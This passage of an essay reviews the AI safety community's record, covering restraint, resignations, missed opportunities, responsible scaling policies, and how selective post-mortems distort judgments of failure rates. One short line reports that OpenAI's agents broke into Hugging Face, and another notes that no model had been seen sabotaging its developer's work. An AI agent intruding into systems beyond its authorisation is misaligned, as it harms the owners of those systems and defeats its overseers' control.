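Ngo gives Irving only some credit for the move, because taking a government job exchanges one kind of power for another. The institute tests models and advises ministers, but no law allows it to block a release, so its benefit depends on persuading companies in private, which outsiders see little of.

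MATS gives its trainees twelve weeks of mentoring, money and office space in Berkeley or London. Members of the community clearly created it, though some of its trainees would have entered the field without it. Whether it does good depends on one's view of the field. If much alignment research speeds up AI, as Ngo believes, then training more alignment researchers could do the same, and he no longer thinks it defensible to promote the field broadly. Someone who finds Marks's defence of that research more convincing would not share this worry.

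The state laws are the newest of the four. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it despite broad public support. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires such developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, with similar requirements, takes effect in January 2027.

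The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, so the community's role in that bill's defeat is on record. Its role in SB 53 is harder to separate from the roles of Newsom's expert panel, other campaigners and companies that preferred a weaker law. It is also too early to know whether either law will prevent an accident. One commenter under *Have we already lost?* worries that the laws most voters want would at best do nothing about extinction, and might make it harder to pass laws that would help.

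Each of the four is a plausible success that someone could reasonably dispute. A critic who brings up FTX, by contrast, doesn't have to prove that it was a failure.

### Decisions to hold back

None of the AI items on Alexander's list is a decision *not* to do something. Restraint is even harder to credit than prevention, because people who keep a dangerous method secret can't take credit for doing so without revealing the method. After somebody else has published it, they can safely say they knew it first, but the claim is hard to check and sounds like boasting.

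The clearest account of the problem is a researcher's reply to *What just happened?*. The researcher, whom other commenters call Jan, works at ACS, a small group that studies the theory of agents made up of other agents. At the group's first retreat, in early 2023, members discussed why language models would do badly at long tasks and what would help. Their ideas included giving a model space to think, as people use a whiteboard, and building a harness, which is software around the model that lets it act and use tools. They saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to their theory.

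Jan concludes that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Jan thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money.

Their silence probably didn't delay AI much. Jan calls the usefulness of harnesses obvious, and within months other people had released programs such as AutoGPT that worked this way. Saying nothing was still a sensible precaution given what the members knew at the time, and they made a sacrifice to take it. A funder who wanted to encourage such choices would have had trouble finding out about this one.

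In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research private by default, in case the results sped up AI. Ngo cites this as an example of giving up prestige for safety. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that this line of research had largely failed, so it may have contained little that anyone could misuse, although outsiders can't judge this without reading it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out mistakes while the work is going on, a drawback that admirers of restraint tend to leave out.

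Another of Ngo's examples is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Google researchers made the technique famous in early 2022, and it greatly improved models' performance on difficult problems. Ngo understands that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream and didn't publicise it widely, for fear of speeding up AI. Ngo's account is second-hand and leaves open how many other people knew. If several did, Janus's silence would have made little difference.

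Ngo finds it notable that the outsiders with the fewest resources make these sacrifices. He originally contrasted them with Amodei in his since-withdrawn claim about OpenAI's paper on model size. Even a former employee writing a history of the subject had missed an act of restraint by the company. Companies may often hold things back without telling anyone, so his contrast between outsiders and companies is weak.

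Anthropic's decision not to release its first chatbot is better known. The company trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. Ngo counts the decision among Anthropic's "laudable moves". It may have delayed the surge of investment in AI by some months, and Anthropic lost the chance to own the first famous chatbot. Of the decisions covered here, this one did the most for the reputation of the people who made it, partly because Anthropic became a large company with reasons to publicize it.

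The restraint didn't last, either. The commenter in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* who asked about Anthropic's trust also asked the company to confirm whether it had dropped its old policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a public launch. Everybody sees the launch of a stronger model, but a company can abandon a policy of restraint without announcing it.

Companies receive far more attention when they announce that they are holding something back. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. *Have we already lost?* mentions that early in 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new Mythos model to the public because people could use it to exploit weaknesses in software. Both decisions may have been sincere, but such an announcement also advertises how powerful the model is,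 so the company benefits from its restraint in a way ACS could not.

### Why a resignation counts for more than a refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He later warned the public about AI. Ngo names him first among the few clear examples of integrity in the field.

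Jan agrees that Kokotajlo deserves his reputation, but points out that someone with even more integrity and foresight would never have joined OpenAI. That person would have had trouble getting noticed, and certainly wouldn't appear in Ngo's post.

A resignation attracts scrutiny because it has a date, a name, an employer with something to hide and sometimes a document to leak, none of which a refusal to apply has. Outsiders also can't distinguish somebody who turned OpenAI down from somebody OpenAI would never have hired, whereas the size of Kokotajlo's sacrifice was known. Some of the extra attention is reasonable, since a former employee can describe what happened inside the company. That makes Kokotajlo's evidence valuable, but it doesn't show whether he or someone who never applied made the better decision.

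Ngo's other examples, which include Yudkowsky's essay in Time, the campaign to pause AI, the directors who dismissed Altman, and Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration, are just as public. He also says that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier, and suspects that the staff gradually got used to the change. He may be right, but people who declined a job at Anthropic for that reason, or who left without saying why, wouldn't be counted.

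Ngo replied that he focuses on a few people because it is easier for others to behave well when leaders visibly do so. Another commenter objected that the leaders Ngo admires gained their influence by making the mistakes he warns against. Jan had already said that this partly applies to Ngo himself, whose readers pay attention to him in part because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

The rest of the exchange was about whether people can be expected to give up so much unnoticed. A commenter named John wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but that refusing was no sacrifice because he would rather stay alive. Jan thinks John can sensibly reason this way and knows perhaps tens of others who can. In Jan's experience, most people's beliefs shift over time until the rewarding job seems harmless or even helpful, so they never consciously accept money for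 doing harm. Being intelligent only helps them find better justifications.

If Jan is right, a field that honours people who leave AI companies but overlooks those who never joined gives ambitious young researchers a reason to join first. The firms Repenning and Sterman studied similarly taught their staff that rescues were the way to get promoted. Jan would rather change the rewards than ask people to keep sacrificing themselves. That would be especially difficult for discoveries, because a researcher would have to tell the funder about a method to be paid for keeping it secret.

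## Missed chances and plans that came to nothing

The researchers at ACS knew what they were giving up when they kept their ideas to themselves, but people often miss a chance without knowing it. Someone who points it out years later may be wrong. Saying in 2026 that the AI safety community should have lobbied governments in 2016 or bought shares in chip makers is easier than showing that either was a real chance.

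Under a strict definition, a missed chance is an option that was available to the people concerned, that they considered or could easily have considered, and that would probably have worked. Passing it up was not necessarily a mistake, since they may have had good reasons at the time to expect it to fail.

### A search for missed chances in 2022

In 2022 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers for great opportunities that the movement had missed. The asker's own example was Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group that effective altruists had not funded when it started in 2018. The asker, who had worked there for two and a half years, acknowledged that the evidence of the group's effect was inconclusive and that the group had grown without effective altruists' help. Most of the readers' suggestions also fail at least one of the three conditions.

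| Suggestion | Available? | Considered, or easily could have been? | Would probably have paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding Extinction Rebellion | Yes | Probably | Disputed, and it grew anyway |
| Getting aerosol scientists onto public health committees before Covid | Doubtful, since donors don't appoint committees | Mainly with hindsight | Yes, if the committees had listened |
| Funding local and student groups before 2016 | Yes | Yes, and leaders debated it | Depends on whether faster growth was good |
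| Supporting policy careers and policy groups | Yes | Yes, and funders thought it risky | Unclear |
| Offering small prizes for ideas and essays | Yes | Yes | Yes, modestly |
| Protecting the world's supply of fertiliser | Hardly, at that scale | Only by someone who expected a famine | No |
| Investing money as well as giving it | Yes | Yes, and one charity had published reports on it | Unknown |

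Only the smallest suggestion, for about $50,000 in prize money, clearly meets all three conditions. The fertiliser suggestion came from a reader who trusted an analyst's forecast of global famine, and possibly the collapse of China, before the end of the year. Anyone who accepted that forecast would have considered this the most serious omission on the list, but neither event happened that year.

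The reader who raised student groups and policy work thought funders had avoided both for fear that they would go wrong. The reader was tempted to call this caution justified because the movement had not suffered a scandal, but also welcomed the FTX Future Fund as a less cautious funder. FTX collapsed within months. The lack of a scandal before the collapse and the scandal that followed are both weak evidence about whether to fund student groups, so the reader's judgment was a small case of outcome bias.

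The asker also noted that a project that succeeds without the movement hardly needed its support, and that the more interesting cases are projects that never took off. Nobody in the thread named a project that had failed for lack of support.

### What 17 people in the field thought had gone wrong

Euan McLean interviewed 17 people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). His standard list of questions included whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes or was still making them. He chose people who were senior, easy to reach, and varied in their opinions and backgrounds.

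| Mistake | People who raised it | A typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract argument | 9 | Long chains of reasoning that nobody had tested |
| Being insular | 8 | Ignoring universities, the social sciences and people who work on AI's present harms |
| Communicating badly | 6 | Sounding too extreme, or too timid |
| Helping to create the three leading companies | 5 | Their existence may have started a race |
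| Deferring to a few thinkers | 4 | If Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom are wrong, so is everybody |
| Being too close to the companies | 3 | Researchers have a stake in their employer's success |
| Calling for a pause | 3 | Safety researchers would have to work on weak models |
| Neglecting policy and the public | 3 | Most people treated government as a dead end |

The counts are minimums because McLean didn't raise every theme with every person. Three people complained about neglect of policy, but the other 14 didn't necessarily disagree. He also warns that nobody from MIRI took part, though he approached several of its staff, which matters because many of the 17 criticised MIRI. The people he reached already took the risk from AI seriously, and one of them, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, the research organisation where McLean worked.

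Neither FTX nor the OpenAI board appears in McLean's report, although he began interviewing four months after FTX collapsed and was still interviewing three months after the board dismissed Altman. The omissions may have innocent explanations. He asked about AI safety, and an interviewee could fairly regard FTX as effective altruism's mistake. Some people spoke to him before the dismissal, and he left a few less popular themes out of his charts. Even so, when he asked people who know the field well an open question, their answers had little in common with the public record. They mostly described habits that had built up over years. Of the eight complaints, only the one about the companies concerns decisions that outsiders have examined at any length.

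### Politics and the public before 2023

Until recently, most people in AI safety hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and then persuade whoever built general AI to use the solution. Jamie Bernardi, one of the interviewees, put this down to rationalists' distrust of governments. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that researchers had convinced themselves the world needed the work they happened to enjoy. According to the reader who raised policy in the 2022 thread, 80,000 Hours began recommending policy careers only in about 2016 or 2017. The same reader recalled that, apart from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, policy projects could find almost no money until about 2020.

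The option was available, and people considered it and turned it down. It is much less certain that it would have worked. A LessWrong reader who largely agreed with McLean's interviewees made the best case for not pursuing it, arguing that the early members had so little political talent that they would probably have failed. The reader also linked a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico to the founding of OpenAI, and thought the early members might have caused more harm of that kind.

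Ngo's history of the period supports the same conclusion. The community did seek influence before 2023, but among the rich and famous. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller with an endorsement from Bill Gates on the cover, and conferences on AI risk attracted Musk. Musk and Altman responded to the warnings by starting OpenAI. A campaign aimed at voters or ministers might have gone better, but there is no reason to assume it would have avoided such surprises.

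There were also few concrete demonstrations of AI risk to show politicians in 2018. *Have we already lost?* argues that people respond much more reasonably to concrete dangers than to abstract arguments, and notes that even in 2024 most demonstrations were academic exercises in getting chatbots to misbehave.

One smaller omission meets all three conditions. Ben Cottier told McLean that the field should have been better prepared for AI risk becoming a mainstream subject, with clear statements of its case and good answers to the usual objections. Preparing these would have taken little money and no access to ministers, and they would have been useful whenever that happened.

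### Deep learning, noticed late

Four interviewees also complained about abstract theory in past research. Two of them singled out MIRI's work on idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect decision-maker with unlimited computing power. Meanwhile, other researchers were building ever more capable neural networks.

The main defence came from Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. He said that nobody had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on when MIRI did this research, so theory was the best work available. It was also unclear that language models would become the leading approach. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recalls that in 2019 the leading approach was reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error in a simulated world. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in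 AI, were then debating whether machines could ever be made to understand human values. Language models later picked up much of that understanding from human text. Daniel Filan told McLean that many people once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He wondered whether people who now expect it to look like a chatbot are making the same mistake.

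Some people did foresee this. In *What just happened?* Ngo recalls that Amodei wrote a long document in about 2018 arguing that large amounts of computing power would be enough, and that Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 to expect general AI in about six years. Amodei never released his document, and Ngo thinks almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg sympathised with Leike's view. Christiano, however, had argued publicly that people might build general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so anyone in the field could have considered that possibility.

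It is less clear that turning to deep learning earlier would have helped. Most of the safety researchers who took language models seriously went on to make them bigger and more useful, and critics now fault them for it. If the whole community had turned to deep learning in 2016, ChatGPT might have come out a year or two earlier.

A middle course was to study neural networks without scaling them up. The LessWrong reader who defended the neglect of politics thought Hubinger's excuse was incomplete on this point. Researchers could have looked for weaknesses in Go programs soon after a strong one became freely available in 2017, as FAR.AI did years later, and could have studied the internals of specialised networks. This would have been cheap, and the idea was easy to think of. But they would have learned only a limited amount because, as a commenter on *Have we already lost?* points out, many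 of the behaviours that worry researchers don't occur in small models.

### Long timelines, unspent money and investments

Yudkowsky has made the sharpest accusation against the funders: that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford thought general AI was decades away and unlikely to be disastrous, and that these views determined where the money went. He cites a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which gave a middle estimate of about 30 years until general AI, and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. He likened this to a well-dressed expert telling the passengers of a sinking ship that it has a 10 per cent chance of going down within the week.

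Yudkowsky posted his belief on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked insiders to refute it. One reply described a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Eight people, not including Bostrom, wrote down when they expected general AI. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median across the group was 2034. Another reply said that several people who advised Open Philanthropy expected general AI within 10 to 20 years.

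These replies show that Yudkowsky was wrong about what people at Oxford believed, but they don't answer his question. He had asked whether anybody with shorter timelines could direct large sums before ChatGPT, and said in advance that dissent inside an organisation wouldn't count. The institute's researchers weren't funders. Nobody can yet say who was right about the date. Cotra's critics can claim only that progress since 2020 has been much faster than her report suggested.

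Funders who expected long timelines missed a chance only if there was something worth funding. The best argument for spending slowly is that in 2016 there was little to fund except OpenAI, which received $30 million, and MIRI, whose plans were also open to objections. A funder convinced of short timelines might simply have given OpenAI more money.

The reply to this is that funders could have used their money to create things worth funding. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* endorsed an estimate that only about 300 people in the world did technical safety research full time, and called this nowhere near enough. A training programme like MATS could have started in 2016 instead of 2021. Funders could have afforded it and the idea was easy to think of, so this may be the strongest case against them. But anyone who shares Ngo's doubts about the field will not count the delay as a loss, because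 an earlier programme would have enlarged that field.

People disagree in the same way about investments that members of the community didn't make. Someone who expected in 2016 that AI would depend on vast amounts of computing power could have bought shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and would now have far more to give away. Few people firmly expected this, and those who did could not have known from that alone which company would profit. Investing in the industry also has drawbacks. Ngo, for example, criticises Situational Awareness, an investment fund with roots in AI safety, for putting $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

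The objection applies even more directly to shares in the AI companies. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor and cryptocurrency pioneer, says he was one of the few who decided against investing in Anthropic, and he cites this as an example of good judgment. Someone looking only at the share price would call it a missed fortune, although it was an act of restraint.

### MIRI's plan to build a safe AI itself

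Dai brought up the investment while arguing with Ngo about a much larger plan. The first instalment of Ngo's history praises the early rationalists for their clear thinking and describes how Karnofsky was misled about general AI for eight years, though Ngo blames him mainly for making a very similar mistake immediately afterwards. In the comment that got the most votes, Dai objected that Ngo had not mentioned that MIRI, for about as long as Karnofsky was misled, had planned to have a small team, which might include only one philosopher, build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to humanity. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

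Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai cited a plan that MIRI had stated in about 2013 and did not clearly retract until much later. He also cited a former employee, there from 2015 to 2017, who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt. He added that by 2016 MIRI was narrowing its aim from an AI that would look after human values in general to one that could carry out a single limited task, enough to stop others from building something dangerous.

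Several readers voted against Dai's claim, and one doubted it because Yudkowsky has said that he lost hope in 2015. But Elmore had made much the same claim to McLean, that MIRI never gave up the goal of building general AI and merely began to put safety first. In his next instalment, Ngo refers readers to Dai's comment and writes that, as he understands it, MIRI justified trying to build AI itself by claiming that AI made in the ordinary way was probably impossible to make safe.

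Ngo's main answer was that MIRI had a plan that "failed gracefully". Its first step was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. MIRI got stuck there but left nothing dangerous behind. OpenAI, by contrast, put money and computing power into systems that nobody understood, and the systems worked. Another commenter agreed that MIRI's attempt had not made the world much worse, but thought that funding OpenAI had made it much worse.

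This is a convincing account of the damage but a weaker defence of MIRI's judgment, because the plan was harmless only if it stalled at the first step. If the mathematics had worked out, a small private team would have tried to build the most powerful machine in history, with little room for error. Ngo replies that people who had solved the mathematics would have understood agents far better and faced a different situation. That may be so, but the outcome would still have depended on a handful of people getting it right.

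A graceful failure also uses up years of work by people who could have done something else. The loss depends on the value of what they produced. Ngo thinks agent foundations is the only branch of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. But one early contributor to the field commented on his post that agent foundations is a delightful field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI that companies are building.

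Ngo's long and often harsh history of the field's mistakes left out one of its most ambitious plans, MIRI's plan to build an AI, until Dai pointed this out in a comment. Ngo accepted the correction, so he wasn't protecting MIRI. The plan was easy for a historian to miss because nobody built the AI.

### The plan of 2024

The plan that many safety researchers followed in 2024 is recent enough for them to remember why they chose it. *Have we already lost?* lists the assumptions behind it. Nobody could stop AI development in the near future, but companies might promise to pause once things became truly dangerous. Researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. They could get useful work out of fairly weak systems and describe the technical problems precisely enough for those systems to work on them.

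People then invested heavily in Anthropic, partly to gain influence. They also built tests of what models can do, developed safety techniques for existing models, and explored ambitious methods that AI might later help to complete. According to the post, the community largely did what it had planned. That makes the plan unusually easy to assess, since nobody can argue that it would have worked if people had tried it.

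In a responsible scaling policy, a company says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Have we already lost?* is by someone who helped write the original proposal, under which companies would halt development if tests showed dangerous abilities they couldn't yet handle. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with looser ones. *Have we already lost?* says that many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model from use, and that xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026.

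In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Newspapers covered this part of the plan's failure because it involved a specific company and date. The change drew no comparable attention to the companies that had never made such a pledge.

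Critics had doubted the promises from the start. Hubinger, one of the 17 interviewees, told McLean that Conjecture, a London AI company, was harming the cause by opposing responsible scaling policies for not going far enough. That criticism, which Hubinger counted among the field's mistakes, now looks much stronger. Concluding that Conjecture was right all along would be outcome bias, since a weak promise can be better than none. But it was foreseeable at the time that companies would keep promises nobody could enforce only while doing so was easy.

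The best argument for the promises is that the alternatives looked worse. Few people thought a halt was achievable, and SB 1047 was vetoed. Written policies also gave legislators a starting point, though SB 53 mostly lets companies decide how strict their safety plans are.

One possible missed chance was a joint promise by several companies, a step between one company's promise and a law. A LessWrong user who replied to Ngo's history proposed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have agreed on a single set of independently run tests and all stopped at the same threshold. Instead, each had its own trigger. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to general AI first. Google DeepMind's policy let it consider whether rivals had already released equally capable models. A joint promise was easy to think of, but the user doubted that it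 would have worked, because it needed strong outside pressure and would soon have had to include other companies. By July 2024, Meta's best model was only one point behind Anthropic's on an index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI.

The research bets had uneven results. *Have we already lost?* says that none of the ambitious programmes has had a big success. One of them was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts that people can understand. It was the favourite among McLean's interviewees, with six votes for it and two people opposed. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area, put it in the "big if true" category, and Cotra thought that simply testing models' behaviour deserved more effort than it was getting. The lack of a big success is not evidence of poor judgment when the people who pursued the work had called it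 a long shot.

Ad hoc methods did better than some people expected. According to *Have we already lost?*, as of April 2026 models still gave fairly honest accounts of their reasoning, and nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage its developer's work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later.

The bet on Anthropic succeeded commercially, but the post's author regrets some of the consequences. The author estimates that the company now employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so the community barely exists outside it. Commenters called this an exaggeration and said it was false for governance, public opinion and policy. The field growth analysis counted only 40 safety workers at Anthropic among about 1,100 in all, so the claim depends on an extremely generous weighting or a much wider definition of safety work. Ngo sees in the bet the same trust in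 a friendly company that led Open Philanthropy to take a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017.

Events outside anyone's control caused some of the setbacks. The author felt on the night of the 2024 election that AI governance had become much harder, and the new administration later reversed policies that the community had counted as progress. A planner in mid-2024 couldn't have known who would win, but could have prepared for both results. One commenter thought the community had missed a chance to win over conservatives. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had publicly taken up evidence of racial bias in leading models, it would have earned their trust and had allies in its later dispute with the government. Anthropic could have done this, but whether it would have worked is a guess, since a single gesture might have looked like opportunism and lost Anthropic support on the other side.

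The plan's last step was to turn the work of AI systems into technical and political solutions. *Have we already lost?* says that people put the least effort into working out this step, and that many hoped to improvise when the time came. Preparing for it was possible and people knew that, so it already meets two of the conditions for a missed chance. Unlike the lobbying that nobody did in 2016, it can still be done.

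## How a selected record misleads, and how to draw a fairer sample

Someone who knows only the decisions that courts, reporters and forum writers chose to examine will misjudge how often the community fails and, judging by McLean's interviews, probably also why it fails. Simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be.

### An invented community

In a made-up example, a community makes 100 decisions, of which 60 turn out well and 40 badly. Reviewers look back at 10 per cent of the good ones and 50 per cent of the bad ones, so they write about 6 successes and 20 failures. A reader who treats these 26 reviews as representative will conclude that about 77 per cent of the community's decisions turn out badly, although the true figure is 40 per cent. Every review may be accurate and fair, because the error comes entirely from the choice of which decisions to review.

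A reader who knew the review rates could undo the error. Call the true failure rate *f* and the apparent one *f′*, and let *k* be the review rate for failures divided by the review rate for successes. Here *k* is 50 ÷ 10, or 5. Reviewers see failures in proportion to *kf* and successes in proportion to 1 − *f*, so

*f′* = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = *f′* / (*f′* + *k*(1 − *f′*))

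With *f′* at 0.77 and *k* at 5, the true share of failures is 0.77 / (0.77 + 5 × 0.23), or about 0.40. The calculation is easier with odds. Reviewers saw 20 failures to 6 successes, or 3.33 to 1. Dividing by 5 gives 0.67 to 1, which is the true ratio of 40 failures to 60 successes.

The trouble is that readers don't know *k*, and the same 26 reviews fit very different communities.

| If reviewers pick a failure… | *k* | True failure rate |
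|---|---|---|
| half as often as a success | 0.5 | 87% |
| as often as a success | 1 | 77% |
| twice as often | 2 | 63% |
| five times as often | 5 | 40% |
| twenty times as often | 20 | 14% |

The value of *k* could be below 1 where organisations review themselves and prefer to write about what went well. Reading more reviews doesn't help, since 260 chosen in the same way would still show about 77 per cent failures. Nobody seems to have measured *k* for AI safety, which would require a list of decisions that includes unreviewed ones. The formula also assumes that people can agree on which decisions went badly, but they disagree about the founding of Anthropic, for example.

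### Failures that hardly anyone reviews

A single value of *k* is too simple, because some failures are much easier to see than others. Suppose 15 of the invented community's 40 failures were omissions and the other 25 were harmful acts, and reviewers still look at half of the harmful acts but only 2 per cent of the omissions. On average they will review 12.5 harmful acts and 0.3 omissions. Omissions then make up 38 per cent of all failures but about 2 per cent of the reviewed ones. About three times in four, the reviewers will see no omissions at all.

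A community that learns from these reviews will act less. Suppose it turns down 15 projects it would otherwise have backed, 5 of which would have failed and 10 of which would have succeeded. Its actual failures rise from 40 to 45, because it avoids 5 harmful acts but adds 10 harmful omissions. But the number of failures that reviewers find drops from about 13 to between 10 and 11, so the community's reputation improves even though its decisions are worse.

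### When one failure outweighs the rest

Counting decisions treats them all as equally important, which they rarely are. If each of the invented community's 60 successes does 2 units of good, 39 of its 40 failures do 1 unit of harm each, and the other failure does 200, the total is 120 − 39 − 200 = −119. The community was right 60 per cent of the time and still left the world worse off. Correcting its apparent failure rate from 77 per cent to 40 per cent would make it look better but miss the harm that mattered most, which a thorough study of the one disaster would capture.

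This is a good defence of the attention people have paid to FTX, if they believe that the harm was of that order. Some evidence also suggests that organisations learn well from failure. Research summarised in the management magazine strategy+business found that after a year, organisations had kept 89 per cent of what they learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they learned from successes. The suggested explanation was that people document a failure in order to fix it and assign responsibility. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, note that statistical studies find large effects, but studies based on close observation of firms tend to find such learning rare.

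Large losses also make a purely random sample risky. If reviewers drew 26 of the 100 decisions at random, their estimate of the failure rate would usually be within about 16 points of the truth, but they would have only a 26 per cent chance of drawing the disaster. Auditors deal with this by checking every large item and a random selection of the small ones. They can then weight each item by how many items it represents. In the original example, each reviewed success represents ten successes and each reviewed failure represents two failures, so the 6 reviewed successes and 20 reviewed failures give the true totals of 60 and 40.

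Checking every large loss works only if reviewers can see them all. If the loss of 200 came from a missed opportunity, reviewers have a 2 per cent chance of looking at it, and everything else adds up to a net gain of 81.

### Why failures alone can't show their causes

Suppose a few insiders made the decision in private in 16 of 20 failures. Reviewers who study only the failures can't tell whether secrecy contributed, because they don't know how many successes were decided the same way. If it was 48 of 60, the share is 80 per cent in both groups and secrecy made no difference. If it was only 12 of 60, there is good reason to suspect secrecy. In AI safety a handful of people made nearly every important decision, good or bad, so almost any post-mortem will show that a handful of people were responsible.

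People are bad at looking for the cases in which something didn't happen. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) review experiments with simulated opinion polls in which participants remembered how many times something had happened but not the rate at which it happened. Working out the rate also means paying attention to the times it didn't happen, which puts an extra load on attention and memory.

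Studying only successes causes the opposite mistake. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that managers mostly see the firms that survived, and that the business press writes mostly about the successful ones. A risky practice can then look good even if it does nothing for firms on average. Suppose 100 firms each make a bold bet and 100 play safe. Half of the bold firms earn 10 and the other half earn nothing and close, while every safe firm earns 5. Both groups average 5, but the surviving bold firms earn twice as much as the safe ones. Someone who studied only the surviving firms would recommend boldness, and someone who studied only the closed firms would blame it for every closure.

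A young founder who studies Anthropic will see a bold bet that succeeded commercially, and one who studies FTX will see a bold bet that ended in prison, but neither learns how many people made similar bets. Statistical methods could correct for missing failures, according to a 2004 Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Denrell's work, but Denrell thinks psychological biases stop people from making this correction even when they know as much about the failures as about the successes.

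### The applicants nobody picked

Funders face a version of this problem because their own decisions determine which results they see. Einhorn and Hogarth made this argument in 1978 and again in their 1981 review. An employer who expects an applicant to do badly doesn't hire them, and so never finds out whether that judgment was right.

Suppose a funder has no ability to pick winners. It receives 100 applications, 70 of which would succeed if funded, and funds 20 at random. It sees about 14 succeed and 6 fail and is pleased with its judgment, though it has turned down about 56 projects that would also have succeeded. Its money and attention may also help some weak projects succeed, which improves its record further. Einhorn and Hogarth modeled this process mathematically and found a wide range of conditions under which people could become and remain overconfident in their poor judgment.

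Occasionally an accident reveals how rejected applicants would have done. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* describes how a new law in 1979 forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had already rejected largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. Researchers later found that these students did about as well as the others. Without the law, the school would have had no reason to doubt its interviews. In the paper's own experiments, participants preferred an interview with random answers to no interview at all, which suggests that faith in interviews is hard to shake.

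Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The paper's example is bail. We can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases them. Any comparison between judges and an algorithm therefore uses only the defendants whom judges chose to release, who aren't a random sample. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, add that the usual statistical corrections for biased samples often can't correct this, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew.

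D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could easily check the cases in which a model would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, because the borrower had either repaid or defaulted. He couldn't check the cases in which the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, because no loan was made. The company could therefore measure the cost of being too generous far more easily than the cost of being too strict.

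D'Amour explains recent work on how to put limits on missing results that can't be recovered. Suppose a funder backs 30 of 100 applications and 18 succeed, and a critic says it should have backed 20 more. If all 20 would have failed, the more generous policy would have had 18 successes in 50, or 36 per cent. If all 20 would have succeeded, it would have had 38, or 76 per cent. The funder's own files can't narrow that range. But if a second funder backed 12 of the 20 and 7 succeeded, the range narrows to between 50 and 66 per cent, assuming that one funder's money works as well as the other's.

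The difference between two decision-makers is easier to measure. If a funder assigns applications to two programme officers at random, each gets an equally good pool, apart from chance. If one officer's grants then produce 18 successes and the other's produce 13, the first must have turned down about 5 fewer projects that would have succeeded, even though nobody knows how many such projects either one turned down. A funder could run this test with its existing staff at almost no cost, if it has enough applications to average out chance. It could also deliberately copy the Texas legislature and fund a few rejected applications chosen at random.

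### Why bad experiences last longer than good ones

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this kind of learning the hot stove effect. People usually attribute an organisation's dislike of risk to its character or culture, but Denrell and March offer the alternative explanation that it follows from how the organisation gathers experience. As Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, someone who repeats what seems good and avoids what seems bad will discover when they have been too optimistic, but not when they have been too pessimistic.

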